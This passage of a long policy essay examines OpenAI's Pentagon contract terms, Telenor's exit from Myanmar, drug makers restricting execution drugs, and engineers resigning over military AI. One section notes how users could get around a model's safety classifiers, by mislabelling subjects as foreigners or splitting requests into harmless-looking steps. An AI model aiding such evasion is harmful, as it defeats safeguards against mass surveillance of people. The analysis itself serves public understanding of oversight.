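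The two courts' reasoning has different implications for other suppliers. If Lin is right, the Pentagon punished Anthropic for speaking publicly, and a company that refused the same terms quietly might have lost only its contract. The D.C. Circuit's reasoning suggests that silence would not have helped, because the refusal alone was enough. Government lawyers also told Lin that the Pentagon would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had made no public statements. There is no comparable case, because no other company has refused the same demand in private and lost its place as a supplier.

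From the start, Anthropic's contract had ruled out the two uses of Claude that the company wanted to prevent, so the military lost nothing that it had previously been allowed to do with the model. But it went from having one model on classified networks, whose maker prohibited both uses, to having several from companies that had accepted lawful use as the basis of their contracts. In June, a presidential memorandum also barred vendors from disabling or modifying, without permission, a model that the military relies on. The contracts that followed the break partly reflected Anthropic's objection. Google's agreement in April named the same two uses, though in wording that does not bind the Pentagon, and OpenAI had announced its own limits within hours of the break.

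## OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

OpenAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" standard that Anthropic had refused. It also said its agreement protected Anthropic's two red lines and one of its own. If that is true, a supplier can keep its limits by staying and negotiating. But OpenAI has published only extracts of the contract, and outsiders cannot inspect the software that is supposed to enforce it.

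### How OpenAI reached the deal

OpenAI was one of the four AI companies that won Pentagon contracts in 2025. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced on 9 February that ChatGPT was joining the Pentagon's AI service for its staff. Albergotti's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI had spent months considering whether its employees would accept this. The company agreed to "all lawful uses" but supplied the same ChatGPT that the public uses, with its standard guardrails, so the model could still refuse some requests. Some employees supported the deal because they did not want xAI's Grok to gain an advantage.

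OpenAI negotiated the extension to classified networks in a few days at the end of February, as the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic were failing. On the afternoon of 27 February, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would let the company build its own "safety stack", the layers of technical, policy and human controls between a model and its use (Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon*). He added that if the model refused a task, the government would not force OpenAI to make it comply. Altman announced the agreement that evening.

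OpenAI published extracts from the agreement the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The company argued that the military needs strong AI models and said it wanted to calm the conflict between the Pentagon and the AI labs. It asked the department to offer every lab the same terms and opposed the designation of Anthropic. Jeremy Lewin, a senior administration official, called the terms the same "compromise that Anthropic was offered, and rejected", according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*.

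### The published terms

OpenAI's three red lines are mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. The contract language it published on 28 February is more qualified:

- **General permission.** The Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes", subject to the law, its own operational needs and established procedures for safety and oversight.
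- **Weapons.** The system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where a human must keep control under the law, regulations or the department's own policy.
- **High-stakes decisions.** The system will not take over other decisions for which the same authorities require a human's approval.
- **Surveillance.** Intelligence work must handle private information in line with the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, and with several surveillance laws and orders. The contract also rules out "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities".
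- **Policing.** The system may support domestic law enforcement only as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act, which limits the military's role in policing, and other law.

OpenAI also described three safeguards but did not publish the contract clauses behind them. It said that the models run only in the cloud, that OpenAI controls the safety stack, and that OpenAI staff with security clearances work alongside the government's users.

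### Autonomous weapons

The weapons clause depends on rules that the Pentagon itself largely writes. The main one, Directive 3000.09, requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous readers who consulted an expert in national security law, points out that the department can change the directive, which does not define "appropriate". An officer who wanted to connect ChatGPT to an autonomous weapon would therefore need the department's approval, but the clause would not require OpenAI's.

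The word "independently" limits the clause further. A model that recommends targets for an officer to approve is not directing a weapon independently, no matter how quickly the officer approves them. By September soldiers were using ChatGPT in the Maven targeting system, and the published clause does not prevent that.

The restriction to the cloud offers more protection. OpenAI does not supply models for "edge devices", which can include the computers on board aircraft and drones. A drone that loses its connection cannot use a model in a data centre, so the restriction rules out weapons that have to keep working when an enemy jams their signals. But Astral Codex Ten objects that a model in the cloud could steer a weapon remotely, as a human pilot does. OpenAI therefore went too far in claiming that autonomous weapons "would require edge deployment".

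### Surveillance and the March additions

The original surveillance clause covered only "private information", which would have left purchased location, browsing and financial data available for analysis, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). US agencies can lawfully buy information about Americans from data brokers, and Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Fortune (2026) that letting AI analyse enough of it could amount to mass surveillance.

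The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency had already bought access to Americans' phone locations without a warrant, and the Pentagon told a senator that the agency's lawyers had approved. Yet when asked whether the contract would allow the analysis of commercial data at scale, Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, replied that the Pentagon "has no legal authority to do this". The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) calls this false, citing a declassified 2022 government report on the practice. Her answer suggests that OpenAI had accepted a lawful-use standard without fully understanding what the government considered lawful.

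On 2 March OpenAI announced the addition of two sentences to the agreement. The first cites existing laws and then bars anyone from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. In the second, the department "understands" this to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring, including through the purchase or use of "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

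These sentences were an improvement. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, said that a ban on using commercial data for intelligence would go beyond current law if the department applied it in good faith. But thezvi's *A Tale of Three Contracts* also quotes him explaining how a determined government lawyer could get around it. The lawyer could argue that "surveillance" means intercepting communications, so analysing purchased records does not count. "Tracking" and "monitoring" could mean following someone over time, which would leave the department free to search once for people who had visited a mosque in Tulsa and booked a trip to New York. Carson co-founded a political group partly funded by Anthropic, but lawyers without that connection found similar problems.

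*Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* (Laperruque, 2026) focuses on the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" in the agreement. Intelligence agencies usually describe the Americans in their large databases as incidental to a search for foreigners. For example, US Special Operations Command bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If 1% of the users were Americans, the military would have acquired the movements of nearly a million Americans without intending to. The government has also long maintained that surveillance includes only collecting data, not searching data it already holds.

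OpenAI also said the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the services without a new agreement. Laperruque considers this a meaningful restriction, but asks what would stop those agencies from having another part of the department run a task for them or getting access through a joint task force. OpenAI published no clause containing the exclusion, and Carson told The Intercept he did not believe it was in the contract. Mulligan said she would want to work with the NSA "if the right safeguards were in place", so OpenAI was not treating the exclusion as a red line.

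### Fixed law and the right to terminate

Critics read the contract as permission for any lawful use, followed by a list of existing laws. Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee, publicly called the passages after "all lawful use" mostly "window dressing". The critics' reading fits the original weapons and surveillance clauses, though the March sentence on commercial data may go beyond existing law.

OpenAI replied that the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", so its limits would survive if the government later loosened those laws and policies. Mulligan said the company intended "applicable law" to mean the law at the time of signing. Howard and Versweyveld (2026) respond in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* that courts would judge lawfulness when the Pentagon uses the system. A contract can include a "freezing clause" that fixes the law on a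 given date, but the published text contains none. They also cite *United States v. Winstar*, in which savings banks had agreed to comply with "all applicable statutes". The Supreme Court held that this wording did not protect them from later changes in the law.

Some of their precedents fit OpenAI's case imperfectly. In one, Congress banned free railway passes, and a railway could then stop honouring the lifetime passes it had promised a couple in 1871. Those cases concern laws that became stricter, whereas OpenAI's critics fear that rules will become looser. A customer can agree to do less than the law allows without restricting Congress. The contract's wording is the decisive weakness in OpenAI's argument. OpenAI's best evidence is that the contract cites Directive 3000.09 by its date, 25 January 2023, but the sentence containing that citation only describes testing requirements. The weapons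 clause itself refers to "Department policy" without a date.

OpenAI also replied that it could end the contract if the government broke the terms. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman 2026) explains why this offers limited protection. Under ordinary federal procurement rules, contractors usually have to keep working during a dispute and seek money afterwards. The contract database HigherGov lists OpenAI's prototype award as an "other transaction" agreement, a flexible type of contract outside those rules, so OpenAI's rights depend on provisions that the two sides negotiated and OpenAI has not published. Even a strong right to terminate would apply only after the forbidden use had taken place. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 has since restricted vendors from disabling models the military relies on.

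### Contractual and technical limits

A contractual limit depends on people to notice violations and enforce it. Suppose an analyst asks ChatGPT to rank the residents of an American city by how often they attend protests. OpenAI would first have to find out, perhaps on a network that few of its employees are allowed to access. It would then have to convince the Pentagon or a court that this was deliberate surveillance as the contract defines it, and by then the analyst would already have the list.

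A technical limit could prevent a misuse that a contract could only penalise, because it acts when the analyst makes the request. Developers can train the model to refuse the request, and a classifier (a separate program that checks requests and answers) can block whatever the model lets through. OpenAI says it can run and update such classifiers and so "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines.

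Technical limits can also fail. A classifier can check the text of a request but not its purpose, and a table of phone locations may not show whether the phones belong to Americans. An analyst could describe the subjects as foreigners or divide the job into harmless-looking steps. If OpenAI sets the classifier to block anything doubtful, it will also stop legitimate intelligence work, and commanders will complain.

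The cleared staff could help with ambiguous cases by asking users what they are trying to do. But a few engineers cannot watch a department of more than two million service members and nearly 800,000 civilians. The legal expert consulted by Astral Codex Ten also doubted that the Pentagon would include the engineers in sensitive work. An engineer who saw misuse might not be allowed to describe it to colleagues without clearances, a problem Microsoft also faced in Israel.

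The largest uncertainty is whether OpenAI may block a lawful use. Tillipman asks which provision prevails if the safety stack blocks something that the "all lawful purposes" clause permits, and the published text contains no answer. In a January memorandum, Hegseth told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Altman told staff he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". He expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted. By this account, the safeguards depend on OpenAI's bargaining power, which will shrink if a rival's model becomes as good.

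Anthropic's earlier contract stated both of its red lines outright, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. OpenAI accepted weaker wording and says it obtained more technical control. Its claim to have "more guardrails than any previous agreement" is therefore plausible for technical safeguards, but not for contract language.

The Pentagon had good reasons to prefer OpenAI's version. It left elected officials and their appointees to interpret the law, and Tillipman notes that it removed the risk of a vendor disabling the system during an operation. Even some critics of military AI object to companies making decisions about warfare, which Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, calls "ultimately state obligations". But a safety stack that blocks a lawful request also interrupts an operation, if only briefly. In September the D.C. Circuit counted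 the restrictions trained into Claude as evidence of a supply-chain risk, and the government could make the same argument against OpenAI if the company's safeguards worked as OpenAI described.

### What the contract documents show

In September 2026 The Intercept reported on more than 400 pages of contract documents, many of them heavily redacted, that it had obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. The documents support part of OpenAI's account. The amended contract of 27 February provides for OpenAI engineers to work within the military, including at combatant commands, which run operations in the field. It also has a section called "System Oversight", which the documents released for Google and xAI lack, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). That comparison is incomplete because the documents for those two companies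 did not yet include their classified agreements. The government redacted the whole oversight section, and it is unclear whether OpenAI or the Pentagon does the overseeing. The visible text describes the engineers as helping government employees use the system, which is different from checking on them.

A version of OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, labelled P00003, required the company to test and refine "Mission Models", which it defined as models that are "designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the government both signed a separate document, dated 6 February, agreeing to an expanded P00003, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026).

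OpenAI says that it never agreed to the phrase. According to the company, the released text was an earlier draft, and the Pentagon removed the wording after OpenAI rejected it. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and a Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the released text was the signed version. Hours later, after the reporters had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation, and days later said that the document was not final. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase was not in any "active" contract, which would also be true if the parties had signed the released version on 6 February and replaced it on 27 February. The 27 February version has the same heading about Mission Models, but the government redacted the text below it.

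The documents therefore prove that the Pentagon asked for minimal refusals, but not that OpenAI agreed. The Intercept, which has been suing OpenAI over copyright since 2024, quotes Khlaaf's view that the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards". The request could also have had a more ordinary purpose, because the public version of ChatGPT refuses to help prioritise targets for airstrikes, which makes it useless to an army planning them. But the definition made no exception for OpenAI's red lines, so a model that refused to analyse Americans' data could have failed to meet it.

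If OpenAI's account is right, the company objected in private to the phrase because it threatened its technical safeguards, and the Pentagon agreed to delete it. That would be better evidence for staying than anything OpenAI announced at the time. Publishing the signed clause would confirm or refute this account, but neither side had provided the full contract when the article appeared.

OpenAI has continued to describe the agreement as stricter than its published text. In September a spokesman said the signed agreement allowed "no use" of OpenAI's technology to direct autonomous weapons or make high-stakes automated decisions. The extracts from February prohibit those uses only where existing rules require human control. Either the unpublished parts of the contract are stricter, or OpenAI's summary overstates the restrictions.

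OpenAI has announced no further change to the restrictions since March. On 17 March it announced a deal to sell its models to defence and other government agencies through Amazon's cloud, for classified and unclassified work, according to Reuters' *OpenAI to sell AI to US agencies through Amazon cloud unit* (2026). There is no publicly known case of OpenAI's safeguards blocking or altering a military use. The company told The Intercept that its tools refuse uses that cross its red lines, but gave no example. Secrecy could hide such cases, so the lack of known cases does not show that the safeguards failed, but OpenAI's main argument for its approach has not been tested in public.

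### Whose voice changed the contract

The March additions show that a supplier can stay and obtain better terms, at least in writing. According to Axios, Altman asked Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, to rework the contract. The two sides agreed on new language within three days of the original deal, but they had not formally signed it when OpenAI announced the changes.

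Tillipman attributes the amendment to the public backlash, including an open letter supporting Anthropic's position signed by hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees. Gao and other staff criticised or questioned the deal, and Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior hardware executive, resigned over it. According to early reports cited by EFF, ChatGPT uninstalls rose by nearly 300% after the announcement, while Claude reached the top of Apple's app chart. Altman admitted that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

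OpenAI had presented the original terms as sufficient, so it had not been seeking the amendment all along. Employees used voice and some customers used exit, and both gave Altman a reason to use voice with the Pentagon. Their effects are hard to separate because the letter, the criticism and the uninstalls came within a few days of each other. But the additions addressed critics' most specific complaint, which was about purchased data. This suggests that detailed public criticism helped determine what OpenAI asked for.

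The Pentagon also had reasons to agree. It had just expelled Anthropic and needed a replacement for Claude on its classified networks. Conceding the point to OpenAI helped its case against Anthropic, and an official told Axios that the new language proved the earlier dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". The concession may have placed few limits on the department if its lawyers read "surveillance" and "deliberate" as narrowly as Carson feared. OpenAI announced no change to the weapons clause.

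## Telenor in Myanmar and drug makers in American executions

The Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI disputes are all less than two years old, too recent to show lasting effects. Two withdrawals in other industries have longer records. Telenor, a Norwegian phone company, sold its network in Myanmar in 2022, a year after a military coup. In 2011, drug manufacturers began keeping their products out of American executions. Both cases are informative because a state wanted to use a supplier's product against people in its power, and its response to losing the supplier is known. The comparison with AI is weak in that Telenor's staff faced an army willing to kill them, and that a drug has a simple recipe that others can follow.

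### Telenor's decision to sell

Telenor, which is majority-owned by the Norwegian state, started its mobile service in Myanmar in 2014 and had more than 18 million customers by 2021, according to SOMO's *Telenor’s role in severe human rights violations in Myanmar*. SOMO is a Dutch research group that later filed a complaint against the company. On 1 February 2021 the army overthrew the elected government and began to arrest, torture and kill its opponents. The junta controlled the licence that Telenor needed to operate and could send soldiers to its office, though it was not Telenor's customer in the way that the Pentagon was Anthropic's.

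The junta wanted historical data from the network, such as call logs and a phone's last known location, and real-time interception of calls and text messages. Myanmar's authorities had been asking for interception for years before the coup. Telenor had bought, installed and tested the equipment and made it "ready for use", but had never switched it on, according to the Norwegian National Contact Point's *Final Statement* (2025). The contact point handles complaints under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. Telenor was unwilling to activate the equipment because of the danger to customers and because European sanctions, which Norway adopted in 2018, covered it.

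After the coup, the pressure to activate the equipment grew. Potkin (2021) reported in *Norway's Telenor says Myanmar unit sale plan followed junta's pressure* that Telenor's head of Asia said the company was selling to avoid breaching the sanctions. The company considered three ways to leave: handing its licence back to the government, switching off the network at once, or selling the business as a going concern.

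Telenor's *We cannot make our employees in Myanmar delete data*, a statement by the same executive, explains why the company chose to sell. The law required operators to keep traffic data even if they gave up their licence, and staff who deleted it or shut down the network would have been defying a military government under a state of emergency. Telenor later told the contact point that its data centre was in an area under martial law, where employees could have faced execution without trial. Deleting the data would have taken so long that the army would probably have noticed before staff finished. Telenor's senior managers could not leave the country without permission while the authorities were considering the sale. A sale would also keep phones working for hospitals, banks and ordinary subscribers, and 734 local employees in work.

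### The buyer and its partner

In July 2021 Telenor agreed to sell its Myanmar business to M1 Group, a Lebanese investment company, for $105 million. The New Arab's *Burmese CSOs launch OECD complaint against Telenor* reports that the business had brought in more than $800 million the year before, and interprets the low price as a sign of how badly Telenor wanted to leave. Telenor argued that the sale would preserve a fourth mobile operator independent of the military.

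That argument failed within months. By November it was public that the junta would require a local majority owner, and M1 found Shwe Byain Phyu, a conglomerate with close ties to the military. Justice For Myanmar's *Norwegian government must urgently stop Telenor Myanmar sale* (2022) called on Norway, Telenor's main shareholder, to prevent the deal. Myanmar Now's *Norway’s Telenor accused of egregious breach of EU sanctions* reported a specific warning that the interception system would pass to a military-linked company. Telenor ran a background check on Shwe Byain Phyu, but never spoke to the company and did not change its plans.

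The sale closed on 25 March 2022, and the new owners received the stored customer data and the interception equipment. As far as the contact point could establish, the contract did not require the buyer to adopt any human rights policies. M1 had only said in conversation that it hoped to continue Telenor's work in this area.

### Evidence of harm to customers

The best-documented harm happened before Telenor left. In 2019 it received 70 requests for historical customer data and complied with 86% of them. In 2021 it received 153 and reported complying with 96%, but the contact point found that it complied with every request after the coup. A single request could cover several people, and the Norwegian broadcaster NRK put the number of customers affected at about 1,300. Two weeks after the coup, Telenor also stopped publishing the authorities' orders because it feared that publishing them would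 endanger its staff.

A class action that a Swedish non-profit brought in April 2026 alleges that Telenor's subsidiary handed over data on two of these customers. One was Zeya Thaw, a prominent opponent of the junta, whom the military arrested shortly after the subsidiary handed over his call logs and later executed. The other was Aung Thu, an activist whom a court convicted under terrorism laws. According to SOMO, the subsidiary had itself assessed both cases and concluded that complying would infringe human rights. Vittrup's *Telenor data transfers linked to arrests and executions in Myanmar* cites a Myanmar news outlet's report that Telenor's data also helped the junta find Ko Jimmy, a veteran student leader whom it executed in July 2022.

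Nobody has yet proved these links in court. The contact point did not investigate individual cases, but thought it probable that Telenor's records could have been "part of a puzzle" that the authorities used to identify people. Banks, apps and other phone companies held other pieces.

Less is known about what happened after the sale. A 2024 expert study, paid for by Telenor, advised people to assume as a precaution that interception was probably active on all four of the country's mobile networks, but it had not observed this. If the assumption is right, customers of the three operators that Telenor had never owned faced the same surveillance, so the sale may not have made Telenor's customers worse off than other people in Myanmar. But Telenor left the new owners an interception system that it had already installed and tested.

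Staying might not have protected customers from interception for long either. Telenor has said its employees would probably have turned on the interception equipment if the army had threatened them. It had also met every request for historical data since the coup, so its presence gave customers little protection from that kind of surveillance.

### The OECD complaint and the court cases

SOMO filed its complaint about the way Telenor was leaving Myanmar in July 2021, on behalf of 474 civil society organisations there that stayed anonymous for their safety. Mediation started only after the sale had closed, and it broke down in 2024 over a proposed fund to help people whose data put them at risk. The complainants wanted $180 million, or $10 for each former customer, while Telenor thought the scheme should only teach people about digital risks.

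In December 2025 the contact point found that Telenor had not met the guidelines. It accepted that the threat to employees was real and that protecting them was a core duty. But it found that Telenor had put its staff first in every case, without asking whether it could also help a particular customer at risk, and that Telenor should have reassessed the sale when the military's associates joined the buyer. It also found that Telenor had no exit plan when the coup came, although the army had never really given up power. An earlier plan could have included storing less data, warning customers how the authorities might use their records, and preparing to evacuate staff.

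Telenor (2025) replied that an employer cannot give instructions that put employees' lives at direct risk. It said the contact point had overlooked critical facts by declining to consider material that Telenor had to keep confidential for safety reasons. It also noted that, until 2022 or 2023, international guidance contained no formal expectation that companies plan their exit before entering a country. This last point is a fair defence against blame, but it does not help the customers.

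In September 2026 Norwegian police raided Telenor's headquarters. One investigation concerns possible complicity in crimes against humanity between the coup and the sale, according to Andersrød (2026), in *Myanmar-saken*. In the other, police suspect that Telenor broke sanctions law by transferring the interception equipment as part of the sale without the foreign ministry's permission, according to The Straits Times' *Norway police investigate Telenor over suspected crimes against humanity in Myanmar* (2026). Telenor had said it was leaving to comply with sanctions, so a conviction for breaking them would undermine its main justification. The company says it is cooperating and "had no real choice". Police are not investigating any individuals.

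Two days after the raid, a Norwegian court allowed the class action to proceed. The plaintiffs are claiming 9,000 euros per customer, according to the Open Society Justice Initiative's *Justice and Accountability Initiative v. Telenor ASA*, and know of at least 1,253 phone numbers. The total is at least 130 million kroner, according to Digi.no's *Myanmar-saken*, which also reports that Telenor denies owing compensation. In October, Telenor appealed the decision to let the customers sue as a group.

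### How drug makers restricted supply

In 2010, most American states that executed prisoners used three drugs in sequence. Sodium thiopental made the prisoner unconscious, pancuronium bromide caused paralysis, and potassium chloride stopped the heart. Hospira, the only American manufacturer of thiopental, planned to move production to a plant in Italy. The Italian authorities wanted a guarantee that the drug would not be used in executions. Hospira could not give one and stopped making thiopental in January 2011.

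Some states had already imported thiopental from a small wholesaler in London. Britain restricted those exports in late 2010, and the European Union began controlling exports of thiopental and similar drugs a year later. US federal agents seized Georgia's imported supply, and a court later ruled that the Food and Drug Administration should not have let such shipments in.

States switched to pentobarbital, a sedative that the Danish company Lundbeck sold in the United States under the name Nembutal. Lundbeck objected to this use but did not want to withdraw a drug that doctors gave to people with severe epilepsy. In July 2011 it introduced controls intended to stop prisons from buying the drug while hospitals still could. Other manufacturers adopted similar ones, which generally work as follows:

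1. The manufacturer stops selling through the open wholesale market and uses one distributor or a short approved list.
2. Distributors agree not to sell the drug to prisons for executions.
3. Hospitals and other buyers sign a statement that the drug is for their own patients and that they will not resell it.
4. The manufacturer checks orders and sales records. If a bottle reaches a prison anyway, it can demand the bottle back, cut off the buyer or go to court.

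Lundbeck reviewed every order itself. When it sold Nembutal to Akorn in December 2011, Akorn agreed to keep the restrictions. In 2016 Pfizer applied similar controls to seven drugs, which closed the last open-market source of approved drugs for lethal injection. More than 20 companies had restricted their products by then.

Some drugs still got past the controls. In 2012 a distributor mistakenly sent Missouri the anaesthetic propofol, made by the German company Fresenius Kabi, and by that autumn the distributor was asking for it back. American hospitals used propofol about 50 million times a year and got most of it from Europe, so European export controls could have caused a national shortage. In October 2013 Missouri's governor postponed an execution and the state returned the drug. The refusal had force because the state's own hospitals depended on the same supplier. But two months later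 Missouri executed the prisoner, Allen Nicklasson, with pentobarbital.

### How states found other means

Missouri and several other states got their pentobarbital from compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs to order and do not need federal approval for each product. Texas turned to one in 2013 when its manufactured supply was about to expire. After the pharmacy's name became public, its owner received threats and angry calls and asked for the vials back, but Texas refused.

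Episodes like this led states to pass secrecy laws that hide the names of suppliers. The laws protect pharmacists from harassment, but they also keep manufacturers from finding out who broke a distribution agreement and make it harder for prisoners' lawyers to check a drug's quality. Secrecy has since grown. *DPI’s 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes false statements by officials and bans on media witnesses at executions. Its publisher, the Death Penalty Information Center, is a non-profit that collects data on capital punishment and often criticizes how states carry it out.

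States also tried drugs they could still buy. Florida first used the sedative midazolam in 2013, and Ohio, Oklahoma and Arizona followed. In 2017 Florida switched to etomidate, an anaesthetic no state had used in an execution. Nebraska used the opioid fentanyl in 2018. Manufacturers sued over some of these purchases. A judge stopped a Nevada execution in 2018 after the drug company Alvogen complained that the state had obtained its midazolam by deception, but Fresenius Kabi failed to stop the Nebraska execution a month later.

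Alabama stopped using drugs to execute some prisoners. In January 2024 it killed Kenneth Smith by making him breathe pure nitrogen through a mask, the first execution of its kind, and by the end of 2025 it had used the method seven times. Louisiana adopted it in 2025. Several large gas companies have refused to supply nitrogen for executions, but their refusals are harder to enforce than those of drug makers because nitrogen makes up most of the air and thousands of businesses buy it. South Carolina went back to the firing squad, which doesn't depend on suppliers that object.

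Officials who support the death penalty have a democratic argument like the Pentagon's. Legislatures enacted the punishment, juries imposed it and the Supreme Court has upheld it, while Pfizer is unelected. In a 2015 hearing on midazolam, Justice Samuel Alito asked whether courts should tolerate a "guerrilla war" against capital punishment by people who had failed to abolish it. In January 2025, President Trump ordered the attorney general to help states get enough execution drugs. The companies can reply that they make medicines to treat patients and have not stopped any state from using another method. The democratic argument has less bearing on the outcome here than in the Pentagon's case because the states found other methods.

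### Executions, delays and botched attempts

Executions fell by more than half in the five years after Hospira's decision. They have since risen above their 2010 level.

| Year | Executions | Year | Executions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 46 | 2019 | 22 |
| 2011 | 43 | 2020 | 17 |
| 2012 | 43 | 2021 | 11 |
| 2013 | 39 | 2022 | 18 |
| 2014 | 35 | 2023 | 24 |
| 2015 | 28 | 2024 | 25 |
| 2016 | 20 | 2025 | 47 |
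| 2017 | 23 | 2026 | 39 by November |
| 2018 | 25 | | |

In *Map of States With Most Executions*, Miller and Mesa (2026) reported in November that there had been 153 executions since the start of 2022. The 2026 figure is that number minus the totals for 2022 through 2025.

The drug controls explain only part of the fall. Executions had already dropped from 98 in 1999 to 46 in 2010, while the manufacturers were still selling freely, because juries were imposing fewer death sentences and courts were overturning more of them. The pandemic also held down the numbers in 2020 and 2021. Florida accounts for much of the recent rise. It carried out 19 executions in 2025 and a record 20 by 19 November 2026, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Florida Conducts 20th Execution This Year* (2026). In August, executions were declining in the rest of the country, according to the center's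 *Florida’s Outlier Status* (2026).

Individual states provide better evidence of delay. South Carolina executed nobody between May 2011 and September 2024. Its officials said they could not obtain drugs despite more than 1,300 enquiries, but they found a supplier within months after the state passed a secrecy law in 2023. Indiana went 15 years without an execution, partly for the same reason. Ohio has not executed anyone since July 2018. Its governor, Mike DeWine, feared that if the state used a company's drugs in executions, the company might stop selling it medicines for patients in public programmes. Some prisoners in these states died of other causes or won their appeals during the delay, so the delay prevented their executions altogether.

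The drugs also expire. In 2017 Arkansas scheduled eight executions in 11 days because its midazolam would expire at the end of the month, and courts blocked four of them. Indiana's governor, Mike Braun, said in 2025 that a dose cost about $300,000 and lasted 90 days, and that he did not want to buy supplies that would expire unused. Indiana still executed Jeffrey Weisheit in November 2026, although his lawyers and some legislators had asked for a pause over concerns about the drug supplier, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Jeffrey Weisheit Executed Despite Urging of Attorneys and State Lawmakers* (2026). Texas has retested old vials and extended their expiry dates.

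Some critics say the refusals made executions crueller by pushing states towards worse drugs. Three executions with midazolam went badly in 2014, which supports their claim. Dennis McGuire gasped for much of the 25 minutes he took to die in Ohio. Clayton Lockett died after 43 minutes in Oklahoma, and Joseph Wood took nearly two hours to die in Arizona. All three states had used faster-acting barbiturates before manufacturers restricted them.

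But lethal injection often went wrong before the shortages. The political scientist Austin Sarat studied American executions from 1890 to 2010 and judged that about 7% of lethal injections were botched, a higher rate than for hanging, electrocution or gas. Staff often have trouble getting a needle into a vein, which a better drug would not solve. This was one of the problems in Lockett's execution. In September 2026 Christa Pike survived two doses of pentobarbital in Tennessee, and her lawyers say the drug probably pooled in her arms instead of entering her bloodstream. In November officials in Texas struggled to find a vein in Reinaldo Dennes, and his spiritual adviser told Miller and Mesa that Dennes had begged to die. Many states turned to pentobarbital after thiopental, so these two cases are poor evidence that a shortage of better drugs causes botched executions. Compounding may have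 affected the quality of some doses, but secrecy laws make that hard to check.

### Assets left behind and supplies that run out

Telenor could leave only once. After the sale it had no say over the network, the records or the interception equipment, and the new owners could use them without its cooperation. Prisons, however, needed new drugs for each execution, or at least each time a batch expired, so manufacturers had many chances to enforce a refusal and states had to keep looking for sellers. A company could also change its policy later, as Pfizer did in 2016, and still affect future executions.

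The manufacturers also had the advantages of safe employees, supportive export controls, and American courts that could enforce their contracts. Lundbeck's sale of Nembutal shows that a company can sell a product and still pass its restrictions on to the buyer. The contact point thought that Telenor should at least have tried something similar with M1. A contract could have bound M1 in principle, but it could not have protected M1's staff from the junta. The contact point accepted that any new owner would probably have had to obey orders.

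An AI model can resemble either case, depending on who holds its weights, the numbers that training produces and a computer needs to run the model. With a hosted model, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and the customer sends requests over a network. The customer depends on the developer for each new answer, as a prison depends on a drug maker for each new dose. Because the customer cannot stockpile answers to questions it has not yet thought of, a hosted model is easier to withhold than pentobarbital, unless the law forbids the developer from cutting off service. How much the customer loses depends on what else it can buy.

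Once a developer has handed over the weights, its position is closer to Telenor's. The customer can run the model on its own machines for as long as it likes, and may also keep the surrounding software and the staff who know how to use it. Anthropic was largely in this position with Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks, since it could not switch off a model it had already delivered. So was Google with the algorithms that the Maven team went on using after Google left.

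Model weights lose some of their value after a developer hands them over, however. Telenor's interception equipment needed software updates before it could work, and sanctions prohibited supplying them. A developer can likewise withhold new versions and technical help. This matters a great deal to a customer that wants the best available model for planning or cyber operations, where last year's model may be far behind, but much less to one with a fixed task such as transcribing phone calls, which an old model can still do well enough.

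Unlike a drug maker, a developer that hosts its model can accumulate records of what people asked and what the model answered. A government may demand these records, as the junta demanded call logs, and if the developer sells the service instead of closing it, the buyer may get them too. The developer can therefore stop future use, as a drug maker can, but still leave sensitive data behind, as Telenor did. It can reduce that risk by keeping fewer records from the start. Telenor could have considered this before the coup but could not safely do it afterwards.

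## Engineers and researchers who resigned or stayed

An employee who objects to a customer has less power than a company such as Telenor or one of the drug makers, because resigning leaves the contract in place and the employer can usually hire someone else.

### Laura Nolan and Project Maven

Laura Nolan was a software engineer at Google in Dublin. In late 2017 a colleague told her that her team would have to help build data centres cut off from outside networks, so that Google could process classified information for Project Maven. She told Internet Health Report (2022) that she took her objections to "pretty much every senior person I could". She also signed the 2018 staff letter against Maven, according to ICRAC's *Laura Nolan*.

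According to Girl Geek X, she left in June 2018. Google had promised that month not to renew the contract, so the protest had already won its main concession. Her "last straw" was Google's AI Principles, published the same month, which ruled out surveillance only if it violated "internationally accepted norms". She argued that no treaty defines such norms, so the wording would allow most of what powerful countries already do. She also expected to speak more freely outside the company.

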